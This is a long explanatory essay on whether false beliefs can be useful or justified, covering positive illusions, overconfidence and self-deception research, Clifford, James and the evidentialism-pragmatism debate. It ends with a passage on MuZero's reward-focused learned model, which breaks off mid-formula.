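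A false belief has to meet stricter conditions to count as adaptive in McKay and Dennett's sense. It must have helped our ancestors regularly, which rules out flukes like the mistaken departure time that would have saved Harry from his plane crash. The benefit must come from believing it, not just from a cautious policy, which rules out the example of the snake in the grass. The false belief itself must also help. A tendency to suspect hidden enemies might be worth having because it is occasionally right, but that wouldn't make each mistaken suspicion useful.

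McKay and Dennett concluded that positive illusions, the flattering beliefs people hold about themselves and their prospects, were the only adaptive misbeliefs among the candidates they considered. Among their critics, Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that evolution relies heavily on false beliefs but that positive illusions are a weak example. Others doubted there was convincing evidence for any adaptive misbelief. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett answered that these doubters were too attached to the assumption that false beliefs do harm.

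### Positive illusions

Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made the original case in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), arguing that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future. They thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. Haselton and Nettle describe later research on men with HIV who were developing symptoms of AIDS. The men's unrealistic beliefs about how far they could control the disease motivated them to look after their health.

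Haselton and Nettle explain positive illusions by the unequal consequences of different errors. If a failed attempt does little harm and success brings a large benefit, it is better to overrate one's chances than to give up. But someone who correctly puts the chance of success at 10% can see that it is worth trying, just as Clooney could. The illusion helps only if people can't bring themselves to try on a 10% chance. That may be true of many people, but it is a claim about motivation that the unequal consequences alone don't establish.

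The explanation is also rather flexible. People tend to underestimate their risk of illness, although the smoke detector principle seems to predict that they overestimate it. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are actually overconfident about their own efforts to stay healthy. Some studies have found that Japanese people criticise themselves where Americans flatter themselves. Others have found that both flatter themselves, the Japanese for being cooperative and respectful, and Americans for being unique and self-reliant. Haselton and Nettle say the theory predicts this, because different societies reward different qualities. They may be right, but a theory that can fit so many patterns gets less support from any one of them.

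Some apparent illusions may not be illusions. In 2011, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that the usual way of measuring unrealistic optimism can make accurate people look optimistic. Suppose that 10 people in 100 have a 50% risk of a disease and the other 90 have a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.9%, so 90 people would be right to say that theirs is below average.

Still, people who overrate themselves tend to feel better. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), Michael Dufner and colleagues combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. Those who overrated themselves were on average more satisfied with life and less depressed, regardless of sex, age or culture. Studies that followed people over time suggested that overrating oneself leads to feeling better later. People who overrated themselves also made a better impression on strangers, but not on those who had known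 them for long. And people who exaggerated their competence or dominance tended to seem less warm.

These results don't show that the *error* does any good. A person's self-rating can be high because it is inflated or because the person really is talented, and a high opinion of oneself might be pleasant either way. Imagine four people whose happiness depends only on how they rate their own intelligence:

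| Test score | Self-rating | Self-rating minus score | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 70 | +20 | 7 |
| 70 | 50 | −20 | 5 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 7 |

The person who overrates herself scores 7 for happiness, and so does the accurate person who rates himself highly. The other accurate person and the one who underrates himself both score 5. The two accurate people therefore average 6, which makes it look as though overrating oneself makes people happy.

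In 2019, Sarah Humberg and colleagues published an analysis designed to tell these explanations apart. They used five studies in which 2,823 people rated their own reasoning ability or vocabulary and also took tests of it. The researchers compared six hypotheses about which self-views go with being well adjusted. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was simply how positive the self-view was. They found a few specific effects of overrating oneself, but little support for the idea that accuracy or slight exaggeration is best.

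This means that false beliefs can still be useful. If thinking well of oneself is good for people regardless of their ability, it is good even for those with little ability, whose high opinion of themselves is false. But the falsehood doesn't add to the benefit, since talented people benefit just as much from a true belief. It also means that accuracy did little good on the measures Humberg and colleagues used, although these left out some things for which people might need to know their own abilities, such as choosing a career.

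If illusions keep people healthy, we might expect depressed people to see themselves more accurately. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported something like this in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, then judged how much control they had over a light. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students judged their control more accurately. Psychologists called this depressive realism, and Haselton and Nettle cite it as evidence that the illusion of control is healthy.

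Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the test in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), with 246 online workers and 134 students. They registered their methods in advance and added a separate measure of overconfidence. They found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression had a weaker illusion of control or were less overconfident. One failed replication doesn't prove that the effect never occurs, but depressive realism now gives little support to the case for positive illusions. That case doesn't depend on it, because an illusion could help some people even if depressed people have illusions too.

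### Overconfident competitors

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler made a more direct evolutionary argument in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two rivals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes it. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the resource only if it thinks it is the stronger. They found that overconfidence spreads through the population as long as the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

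To see why, imagine an animal facing an equally strong rival that is certain to claim a resource worth 10. If a fight costs 2, the expected payoff of claiming is

0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

An animal that knows it and its rival are evenly matched doesn't think it is stronger, so it doesn't claim the resource and gets nothing. One that slightly overrates itself claims and gets 3 on average. If a fight costs 8, the overconfident animal loses 3 on average, so against a rival that always claims, overconfidence helps only if the resource is worth more than twice the cost of a fight. Overconfidence helps in more cases if the rival sometimes backs down. If the rival claims only half the time, the overconfident animal gets an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (5 − 8), or 3.5, even when a fight costs 8.

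But the accurate animal does badly only because the model gives it a timid rule. It could instead claim the resource whenever its chance of winning is greater than the harm from fighting divided by the resource's value. If a fight does 2 units of harm, the resource is worth 10 and the rival is certain to fight, the animal would claim whenever it had more than a 20% chance of winning. It would do as well as the overconfident animal against an equal rival, and it would avoid a much stronger one. McKay and Efferson's objection therefore applies here too. Johnson and Fowler show that boldness can be an advantage, but false beliefs do better in their model only because it allows no other way to be bold.

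### Fooling oneself to fool others

In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who knows he is lying may look nervous or contradict himself, which is less likely if he believes his own exaggerations. If other people are good at spotting a bluff, a sincere false belief will therefore work better than an accurate belief combined with a policy of bluffing.

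Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in two experiments with 688 people in all, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). The participants did a difficult mental task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing people, face to face, that they had done better than others. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated how well they had done. Those who knew they would have to persuade somebody were more overconfident than the rest.

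Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave people partly random feedback on their performance, so some became more confident than others by luck. Those who did were more persuasive when they met their evaluators. Because the feedback was partly random, this result suggests that confidence made people persuasive, and not just that able people were both confident and persuasive.

With Egon Tripodi, they looked for similar effects at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side to defend. *Self-Persuasion* (2022) reports that debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards their assigned side, and that they became more confident in that side. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing arguments from both sides. Offering ten times as much money for accurate answers didn't remove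 them either, which makes it unlikely that the debaters were just pretending.

This is the best evidence that false beliefs can be useful in themselves. It also fits Dufner and colleagues' finding that people who overrate themselves impress strangers but not those who know them well, who have had time to find out the truth. That limits the benefit, especially in the small groups our ancestors probably lived in. And if everybody exaggerates, listeners have reason to discount everybody's claims. In these experiments too, confidence persuaded the evaluators, and it would presumably have done so just as well if it had been justified.

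McKay and Dennett's verdict on positive illusions therefore seems too strong. There is good evidence that confidence can make people feel better and persuade others, and some people can be confident only if they are wrong. But life satisfaction and success in an interview aren't the same as leaving more descendants, and none of these studies shows that natural selection favoured the errors. Most of the behaviour that error management theory explains doesn't require false beliefs.

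The hopeful patient may still be an example of a useful false belief, whether or not the benefit justifies holding it. But the belief would be safest for someone who didn't have to make decisions like the one about the business lease, or who let somebody better informed make them.

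## Whether usefulness can justify a belief: the shipowner, the climber and the bribe

Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of a false belief can be a reason to hold it. Evidentialists think they never can, because only evidence counts, while pragmatists about reasons think they sometimes can. Until recently, evidentialism seemed to be the clear majority view among philosophers who study knowledge. Logins (2022), in *An Application of the Erotetic View*, says it has lost that status and the debate is now deadlocked.

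### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. The owner has begun to doubt that the ship is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts in Providence and dismisses suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

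Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, however sincere his belief was. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though no one would have found him out. The owner was wrong to hold the belief because he got it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them, and what later happens to the ship can't change that.

Clifford thinks the owner was wrong to believe that the ship was sound, as well as to send her. One might object that only sending her was wrong, since he could have had her inspected however sure he felt. Clifford agrees that he should have, but argues that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. He adds that even a belief nobody acts on makes the person who holds it readier to accept others like it. He compares this with theft, which may do the victim no harm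 but makes the thief dishonest. In the same way, he says, believing without evidence makes people credulous, and a society that lost the habit of testing things would sink back into savagery. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Someone can easily agree with Clifford about the shipowner and still reject this rule. Hundreds of lives depended on the owner's belief, and few beliefs are like that. Clifford extends the rule to all beliefs because he thinks careless believing does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* points out that this makes his argument pragmatic, though the benefits are moral rather than selfish. But if unsupported beliefs are wrong because of the harm they do, one that does a great deal of good and very little harm might be an exception. The hopeful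 patient's belief in a 60% chance of recovery could be one, at least if the patient makes no commitments, such as signing a lease, that rely on it. Clifford would answer that the belief still makes the patient more credulous. That may be true, but it is a factual claim for which he offers no evidence.

An evidentialist can instead say that the evidence settles what it is reasonable to believe, whether or not anybody suffers when people ignore it. This view is easier to defend than Clifford's, but it needs a different argument.

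### The climber

William James gives a case that seems to count against Clifford in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, an extract from one of his essays. He imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and gets stuck where he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels confident, he will probably succeed. But if he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to rely on something unverified, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, and then fall.

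Clifford could let the climber jump, because he said that we often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence doesn't justify belief. But this only allows the climber to jump without confidence, and he needs confidence to land safely. McKay and Efferson's George Clooney is different, because he could be bold without any false beliefs.

Suppose that the climber's chance depends on his confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

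chance of success = 0.4 + 0.4 × confidence

His confidence is accurate if it equals his chance. Writing c for both,

c = 0.4 + 0.4c, so 0.6c = 0.4 and c ≈ 0.67

A climber with accurate confidence therefore succeeds about 67% of the time. One who is completely certain succeeds 80% of the time, although he should be only 80% sure. Out of 1,000 climbers, about 133 more would survive if they were all certain than if they all had accurate confidence.

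Evidentialists can partly agree with James, because the fact that confidence helps is itself evidence about the leap. A climber who starts with no confidence can see that his chance is 40%. If he becomes 40% confident, his chance rises to 56%. If he then adjusts his confidence to match, his chance rises to about 62%, then 65%, and so on towards 67%. The evidence supports his confidence up to that point, so he would only have to go from 67% to certainty for the sake of the benefit.

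If the formula were different, and the climber's chance of success equalled his confidence, any level of confidence would be accurate. The evidence would then leave open which level to choose, and it would seem perverse to choose 10% over 100%. This is the best version of James's case, because the climber gives up no accuracy.

Andrew Reisner uses an example of this kind against evidentialism. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, imagines a scanner that detects which number you believe a screen will show next. If you expect a positive number n, the screen shows ½n + 1. If you expect zero or a negative number, it shows ½n − 1. If you expect 28, for example, you get 15. Only two expectations come true:

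½ × 2 + 1 = 2  
½ × (−2) − 1 = −2

If you have no particular expectation, the screen shows 16, and since you know how the machine works, you can't reasonably stay undecided either. Reisner concludes that you ought to believe either that the screen will show 2 or that it will show −2, although you have no evidence for either until you believe it. If someone offers a prize for believing that it will show −2, Reisner sees no good objection to choosing that belief for the prize.

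This is a strong argument against the view that *only* evidence can be a reason for belief, and it doesn't assume that benefits are reasons. But it is compatible with a slightly weaker view, that every reason for a belief has to do with its truth, because each of the two beliefs would be true if you held it. The prize only breaks a tie between them, so the argument doesn't show that a benefit could justify a belief that would be false.

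### What James allowed

The rule that James himself defended is narrower than people often suppose. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he says that our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and wishes, may settle what we believe only when four conditions hold:

- The option is live, meaning that both possibilities appeal to the person as real ones. James's audience could not take seriously the idea of believing in the Mahdi, the awaited leader in Islamic tradition, but he thought an Arab listener could.
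- It is forced, meaning that there is no third course. Choosing whether to go out with an umbrella or without one isn't forced, because one can stay at home.
- It is momentous, like an invitation to join a North Pole expedition that will never come again.
- The intellect can't settle the matter.

The hopeful patient fails the last condition, because the medical evidence points to a 20% chance. So James's essay doesn't justify believing the chance is 60%, whatever other pragmatists might say. It doesn't justify the shipowner's belief either, because he could have settled the matter by having the ship examined.

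James's main argument is that Clifford treats two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, as if they were one. A person who believed nothing would avoid every error but would also believe no truths. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

The difference between the aims is easy to see if we score beliefs. Let a true belief earn 1 point, a false one lose w points, and suspending judgement score 0. By the same reasoning as for the smoke alarm, believing a proposition with probability p has an expected score above zero when

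p > w/(1 + w)

Someone who minds an error as much as she values a truth has w = 1 and should believe whatever is more likely than not. If she minds errors nine times as much, she should believe only what is more than 90% likely. She can't work out what w should be from evidence about a proposition, which affects only p. James is right that the choice of w depends on what she cares about, and it matters even to someone who cares only about truth and error.

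The scoring supports only part of James's view, though. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person with a low w has just as good a reason to believe the proposition as to believe its opposite. Choosing between them requires some other basis, and James thought our wishes could provide it.

His reason was that some truths are available only to people who believe first. A man who refuses to assume that anyone likes him until he has proof will probably never be liked. A few robbers can hold up a train because each passenger expects to fight alone, but if the passengers all trusted one another to resist, nobody would try to rob trains. James thought religion might be similar, and that we might never get evidence of God unless we were first willing to believe.

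Many of these examples seem to require only action, not belief. A shy man can be friendly to people while unsure whether they like him, and somebody can go to church to find out whether there is any truth in it. Clifford would allow both, since he permits acting on probabilities. The climber is a better example than most of James's other examples, because trying to jump confidently is no substitute for feeling confident.

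### The bribe

The climber's belief helps to make itself true. To test whether a benefit alone can justify a belief, we need a case where the benefit has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Suppose Mara has just looked into a tin and seen biscuits. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if she believes at noon that the tin is empty. He will check with a brain scan, which she can't fool by pretending.

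The ancestor of this offer is the wager that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal put forward in the seventeenth century. Pascal said that reason can't tell us whether God exists, so we should look at what we stand to gain. If p is the probability that God exists, and believers then enjoy infinite happiness, the expected utility of believing is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

for any p above zero. Not believing is worth only a finite amount, so Pascal thought we should believe however unlikely God's existence may be.

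A standard objection is that other gods could make the same offer. If each of a hundred gods promised infinite happiness only to its own followers, following any of them would have infinite expected utility, so the calculation would give no reason to choose one over another. James complained that the argument persuades only people who already have some tendency to believe. He added that if he were God, he would enjoy turning away anyone who had believed because of such a calculation.

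Pascal's reward also differs from Mara's because it depends on the belief being true. A believer gets infinite happiness only if God exists. The billionaire will pay Mara to believe that the tin is empty, which she has just seen is false. If the money is a reason for her to believe it, usefulness can be a reason for belief independently of truth.

### Why the money seems the wrong sort of reason

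Mara can't simply decide to believe that the tin is empty. Evidentialists used to conclude from this that only evidence can give people reasons to believe. They argued that people can't have a reason to do what they can't do, and that people can believe only what they take the evidence to support.

Reisner replies that the argument fails on every reading of "can". If it means "can by deciding to", Mara has no reason to believe that the tin is full either, because she didn't decide to believe that. If it means "can, given her present state of mind", then people who ignore evidence have no reason to take notice of it, since in their present state they can't. And if it means "can by any means", hypnosis or a knock on the head might produce the belief, so the bribe could be a reason after all. This reply seems right, so the argument fails, though it doesn't beg the question against pragmatists.

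Nishi Shah offered a better one. When people ask themselves whether to believe something, he observed, they find themselves asking whether it is true. Philosophers call this transparency. If Mara wonders whether to believe that the tin is empty, she will look in the tin, and the million dollars won't help her with what she finds there. Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, combines transparency with a claim about reasons, which Gava's lecture notes *Shah, A New Argument for Evidentialism* set out in steps. In outline:

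1. A consideration is a reason for Mara to believe something only if it could move her towards believing it by serving as a premise when she deliberates.
2. When she deliberates about whether to believe it, the only question she can ask is whether it is true.
3. Only evidence bears on whether it is true.
4. So only evidence can be a reason for her to believe it.

Reisner doubts the second step, because people sometimes reason from what they want. A dying man may think that ceasing to exist is too terrible to contemplate, and conclude that he will live again. Shah can answer that this works only while the man doesn't notice what he is doing. In *Debunking Doxastic Transparency* (2022), Sullivan-Bissett describes transparency as a limit on *conscious* deliberation. The man would probably lose his conviction if he consciously thought, "I believe this only because the alternative frightens me."

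The first step is more doubtful. Logins discusses a person, call him Sam, who doesn't know that the building he is in is on fire. The fact that the building is on fire and Sam doesn't know it is a good reason for him to check. But he could never use that fact as a premise, because once he learned of the fire, it would no longer be true that he didn't know. So a person can have a reason that he can't use in his reasoning. If this is true of checking a building, evidentialists have to explain why it can't be true of believing. Anyone who insists that reasons for belief must work through deliberation about truth is assuming most of what Shah set out to prove.

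Philosophers also disagree about why belief is transparent. Shah and David Velleman explain it by a norm that beliefs ought to be true. Benjamin Wald rejects their explanation, and *The transparent failure of norms* (Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof 2019) argues that a norm of this kind can't explain transparency. If these critics are right, transparency may be just a fact about human psychology, and it is harder to see why it should settle what we have reason to believe. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that Shah's first step causes trouble for evidentialists too, and that only pragmatists can avoid it.

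The most common evidentialist reply to bribes is that the money gives Mara a reason to *make herself have* the belief, which is different from a reason *for* the belief. She may have an excellent reason to visit a hypnotist before noon. But if someone asked her why she thought the tin was empty, "because I'll get a million dollars" would be no answer. Pamela Hieronymi explains the difference by the question each reason bears on. The money bears on whether it would be good to have the belief, but not on whether the tin is empty.

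Thomas Kelly supports the distinction with the example of an agnostic who decides that believing in God would benefit her. She attends services, avoids sceptics and eventually comes to believe. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. She sees that her belief no longer benefits her, but that won't make her give it up. Kelly concludes that she never based the belief on its usefulness. By contrast, someone who exercises only for his health will usually stop when his doctor tells him that exercise is harming him.

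This shows a real difference between belief and action, but the difference concerns what people base their beliefs on. A pragmatist can accept that nobody bases a belief directly on a bribe and still say that the bribe justifies having the belief. To rule this out, Kelly also needs the claim that something can justify a belief only if the person could base the belief on it. That claim is close to Shah's first step.

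Reisner's objection to Hieronymi is less convincing. He says that the effects of answering a question may bear on the question itself, as when a friend asks whether her expensive new painting is tasteful and one considers her feelings. But her feelings affect what one should *say* about the painting, and don't seem to affect whether it is tasteful or what one should privately think of it.

### Whether pragmatists have a better argument

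Stephanie Leary thinks that evidentialists have to explain why reasons for belief should work differently from reasons for action. If exercising regularly would make Joseph happier, he has a reason to exercise. Likewise, if believing in God would make Mary happier, she seems to have a reason to believe in God. The benefit is the same, so Leary says we should treat the cases alike until somebody shows a relevant difference.

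Transparency may be that difference. Joseph can start exercising simply because it will make him happier, but Mary can't start believing something simply because the belief will make her happier. Evidentialists may not have shown that this matters, but Leary hasn't shown that it doesn't, so treating belief like action by default favors pragmatists without justification.

Susanna Rinard describes a patient who has about a 20% chance of surviving an illness if she believes she will survive, and about a 5% chance if she doesn't. Rinard finds it obvious that this is a good reason to believe. The patient is hard to blame, since believing makes her four times as likely to live. But her belief will be false in four cases out of five, whereas the climber's plain belief that he will make the leap is true in four out of five if he is fully confident. An evidentialist can say that Rinard's patient has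 an overwhelming reason to get herself to believe, and that we approve of her for that reason.

Rinard holds that only the benefits of a belief ultimately count as reasons for it. Evidence seems so important, she says, because following it is usually in our interests. Her view is simple, but she accepts that it could then be rational to believe a contradiction if the rewards were high enough. She attributes the idea that this is inherently wrong to evidentialist thinking. Her position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks believing a contradiction is irrational whatever the reward.

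Moderate pragmatists count both evidence and benefits as reasons for belief, so they have to explain how the two combine. If a million dollars justifies Mara's believing that the tin is empty, they need to say whether ten dollars would too, and whether it would take more money if she had looked twice. Some philosophers have proposed ways of weighing evidence against benefits, but Selim Berker has argued that the two can't be combined. One way to avoid the problem is to count benefits only when the evidence is evenly balanced. That view is close to James's, and it gives Mara no reason to believe the tin is empty.

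Some pragmatists appeal to promises and friendship. In an example that Reisner adapts from Berislav Marušić, two statisticians are about to marry. They know that many marriages in their community end in divorce and that they are unlikely to be exceptions. If a sincere promise to stay together requires believing that one will, they seem to have a reason to believe against the evidence. Sarah Stroud argues that friendship requires giving less weight to evidence of a friend's disloyalty than a stranger would. But Logins notes that Stroud admitted such beliefs seem somewhat irrational. The statisticians are also a little like the climber, because whether they stay together depends partly on their own resolve.

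Reisner's best argument is meant to block the appeal to reasons for *bringing about* a belief. Suppose something terrible will happen unless you believe a certain falsehood. You already believe it, through carelessness. You have no wish to believe it, and any attempt to make yourself believe it would cancel the benefit. So you haven't done or wanted anything that you had a reason to do or want, yet your belief has prevented the disaster. According to Reisner, evidentialists have to say that nothing about you is as it ought to be, and he thinks only someone too attached to a theory would say so.

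Evidentialists can reply that it is extremely fortunate that you have the belief, but that good fortune isn't a reason. If somebody's rare blood group allows doctors to save a life, it is good that she has it, though she never had a reason to have it. A pragmatist will answer that beliefs, unlike blood groups, respond to reasons. But beliefs respond to evidence and apparently not to bribes, which is what started the argument. At this point each side is relying on its own view of what a reason for belief is.

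Logins tries to end the deadlock by distinguishing two things people may want when they ask "Why believe it?": reasoning that leads to the belief, or an explanation of why someone ought to have it. He argues that a bribe can't serve as part of the reasoning but may be part of the explanation. This explains why both sides find their own verdict natural. But the distinction isn't quite neutral. If the money helps to explain why Mara *ought* to believe that the tin is empty, then pragmatists are right about what she ought to believe, and evidentialists are right only about how she could reason her way to that belief.

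In Mara's case the disagreement may not matter much. Both sides can agree that the money is no evidence about the tin, that it gives her a good reason to find a hypnotist, and that she will have a false belief if the hypnotist succeeds. They disagree only about whether to say that she believes as she should. This has practical consequences only when someone treats a reason for having a belief as if it were also evidence that the belief is true. The shipowner made this mistake when his wish to avoid paying for repairs led him to think he had grounds for trusting the ship.

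### One falsehood for many truths

Suppose we ignore money and happiness and care only about believing truths. A single false belief would sometimes lead to many true ones, so even then we might have reason not to follow the evidence.

Berker discusses an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She is a bad liar, so she can get the money only if she comes to believe in God. The grant is in effect a bribe whose reward is true beliefs, because it would let her discover a great many important truths. If having true beliefs is the goal, and a false belief is the best means to it, she ought to believe in God.

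Hilary Greaves has an example in which the false belief has an even more direct effect. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each of them has a 50% chance of coming out. We can measure the error in each of her beliefs by the square of the difference between her confidence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Her expected total error is then:

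Believing in the child she sees: 0 + 10 × 0.5² = 2.5  
Denying that the child is there: 1 + 10 × 0 = 1

Emily can be exactly right about the other ten children if she denies what is in front of her eyes, and doing so more than halves her total error. Yet it seems absurd to say that she ought to deny it.

One could avoid this result by judging whole habits of belief instead of single beliefs, and approving of those that usually lead to truth. Berker has a counterexample to this too, in which a man believes that any number he considers isn't prime. He is right for 75% of the numbers up to 100 and about 92% of those up to a million, and the figure keeps rising towards 100% as the range grows. But the fact that most other numbers aren't prime does nothing to justify his belief that 17 isn't.

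Berker's explanation is that we must judge each belief by the evidence for that very proposition. We can't make up for a bad belief about one thing with good beliefs about others, just as many people think it wrong to sacrifice one person for the benefit of several. This seems right about Emily. But then evidentialists can't defend following the evidence simply as the best way to collect truths, since sometimes it isn't. They have to say that we should judge each belief separately by its own evidence. That may be correct, but it is very nearly evidentialism itself, so pragmatists can fairly ask for a further argument.

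### When a mistake would matter more

A position between the two, called pragmatic encroachment, holds that benefits are never evidence, but that the practical stakes affect how much evidence a person needs.

The usual example is the bank case, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992. A couple are driving home on a Friday afternoon and mean to pay in a cheque, but the queue at the bank is long. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and says he knows it will be open tomorrow. If little depends on it, most people find this acceptable. Now suppose that an important payment will fail unless the money is in the account by Monday, and his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. It then seems natural for him to admit that he doesn't know. His evidence about the bank's hours has hardly changed, but the consequences of being wrong are now more serious.

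Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, use a similar pair of cases. A friend has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right in the fridge is almond butter. The other two are tuna and peanut butter, and the peanut butter looks just like the almond. When a guest with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah seems to know which sandwich it is. But if the guest is her nephew, who has a deadly peanut allergy, she seems not to know, and sensibly gives him the tuna. Ross and Schroeder explain this by the principle that if someone knows something, it is rational for her to act as if it were true.

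The sums behind such cases are familiar from the smoke alarm. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, describes a man who is 99% sure that he can cross a plank to reach his lunch. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put is worth −1, and falling is worth −1 if there is a shallow ditch below but −1,000 if there is a deep chasm. The expected utilities of crossing are:

Ditch: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98  
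Chasm: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

He should cross the ditch but not the chasm, although he is equally confident that he would get across either one. According to the principle about knowledge and action, he may know that he would get across the ditch but can't know that he would get across the chasm.

Some philosophers explain this by defining belief as being confident enough in something to act on it, so believing something takes more confidence when more is at stake. Ross and Schroeder prefer to say that a belief is a habit of treating something as true in one's reasoning, which people can override when a mistake would be very bad. MacFarlane objects that people would have to keep track of the probabilities and the stakes anyway to know when to override the habit. He compares such people to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to watch the road all the time in case of trouble.

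Pragmatic encroachment can explain why the shipowner needed far more evidence than someone guessing from the shore whether the ship would arrive. It also avoids Clifford's strict treatment of trivial beliefs, because how much evidence is enough depends on what might go wrong. But it doesn't allow Mara to believe that the tin is empty, since a million dollars doesn't change what she saw. It doesn't help the climber either, who wants permission to be *more* confident than the evidence warrants.

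However, it has the odd consequence that if the couple found another way to make their payment, the husband could come to know that the bank will be open tomorrow without learning anything more about the bank. DeRose avoids this by saying that only the standards for using the word "know" have changed. Another possibility is that the husband knows in both cases, but knowledge isn't always enough to act on when a mistake would be disastrous. This gives up Ross and Schroeder's principle, but it keeps what a person knows independent of what he stands to lose. A shipowner with good evidence could then know that his ship was sound and still do wrong by sending her out without an inspection.

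## MuZero, a planner that models only what affects reward

Mara couldn't believe something just because the belief would benefit her, but engineers can train a program's internal states solely to help it earn reward. The best-known example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It plans by looking ahead in a model of the game, and training adjusts that model only to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves. Errors about anything else don't affect the training.

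MuZero learns by reinforcement: it plays, receives a numerical reward such as points or a win, and changes its weights to get more. Its predecessor AlphaZero looked ahead in board games using the actual rules, which its programmers supplied. Programs that had to learn how a game worked usually tried to predict the whole next screen, including details that had nothing to do with the score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, dropped that requirement. (The journal version came out in 2020.)

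### Three functions and a search

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks. The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each next move (the policy) and an estimate of future reward (the value). Looking one step ahead therefore works like this:

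s₀ = h(observations so far)  
r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁)  
p₁, v₁ = f(s₁)

To look further ahead, the program applies g to s₁ and another action, then applies f to the resulting hidden state. It never turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board.

There are too many sequences of moves to try them all, so MuZero explores a growing tree of them. On each pass it starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches one it hasn't tried. In slightly simplified form, a move's score is

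Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of trying the move so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has tried all the moves from that position. Suppose P is 0.5 for each of two moves. The search has tried the first 12 times with an average of 0.6, and the second 4 times with an average of 0.5. The first scores about 0.79 and the second 1.0, so the search tries the second, which looks a little worse but is less explored. It then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at the end, and updates the averages. After 800 passes in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero picks a real move, favouring those the search tried most.

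To train its model, the program takes part of a game it has played and runs the model through the same moves for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the game's outcome (or, in Atari, with later rewards and a later estimate), and the policy with the moves the search preferred. Gradient descent then reduces the three errors together. If a cloud drifts across the screen without affecting the score, the hidden state can leave it out without causing any of these errors.

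The hidden states need not correspond to possible positions. For example, MuZero's search can continue past checkmate, where no legal moves remain. These imaginary moves do no harm because training keeps the predicted value the same however far the search goes past the end of the game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it beat R2D2 on 42 of them. These were records in 2019. The original model could not represent chance, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a successor that can play backgammon, which uses dice.

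In Go, the learned model worked as well as the real rules even when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, looking further ahead soon stopped helping, perhaps because the model was less accurate. Moving a single stone in Go can change who wins, so a model that predicts the winner well probably has to represent most of the board. The success at Go is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a planner can work well without a true model of its environment.

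### When two models are equally good

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact account of what a model like MuZero's has to get right. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as how much reward to expect from there. One step of planning works out a new value for a state s:

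(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

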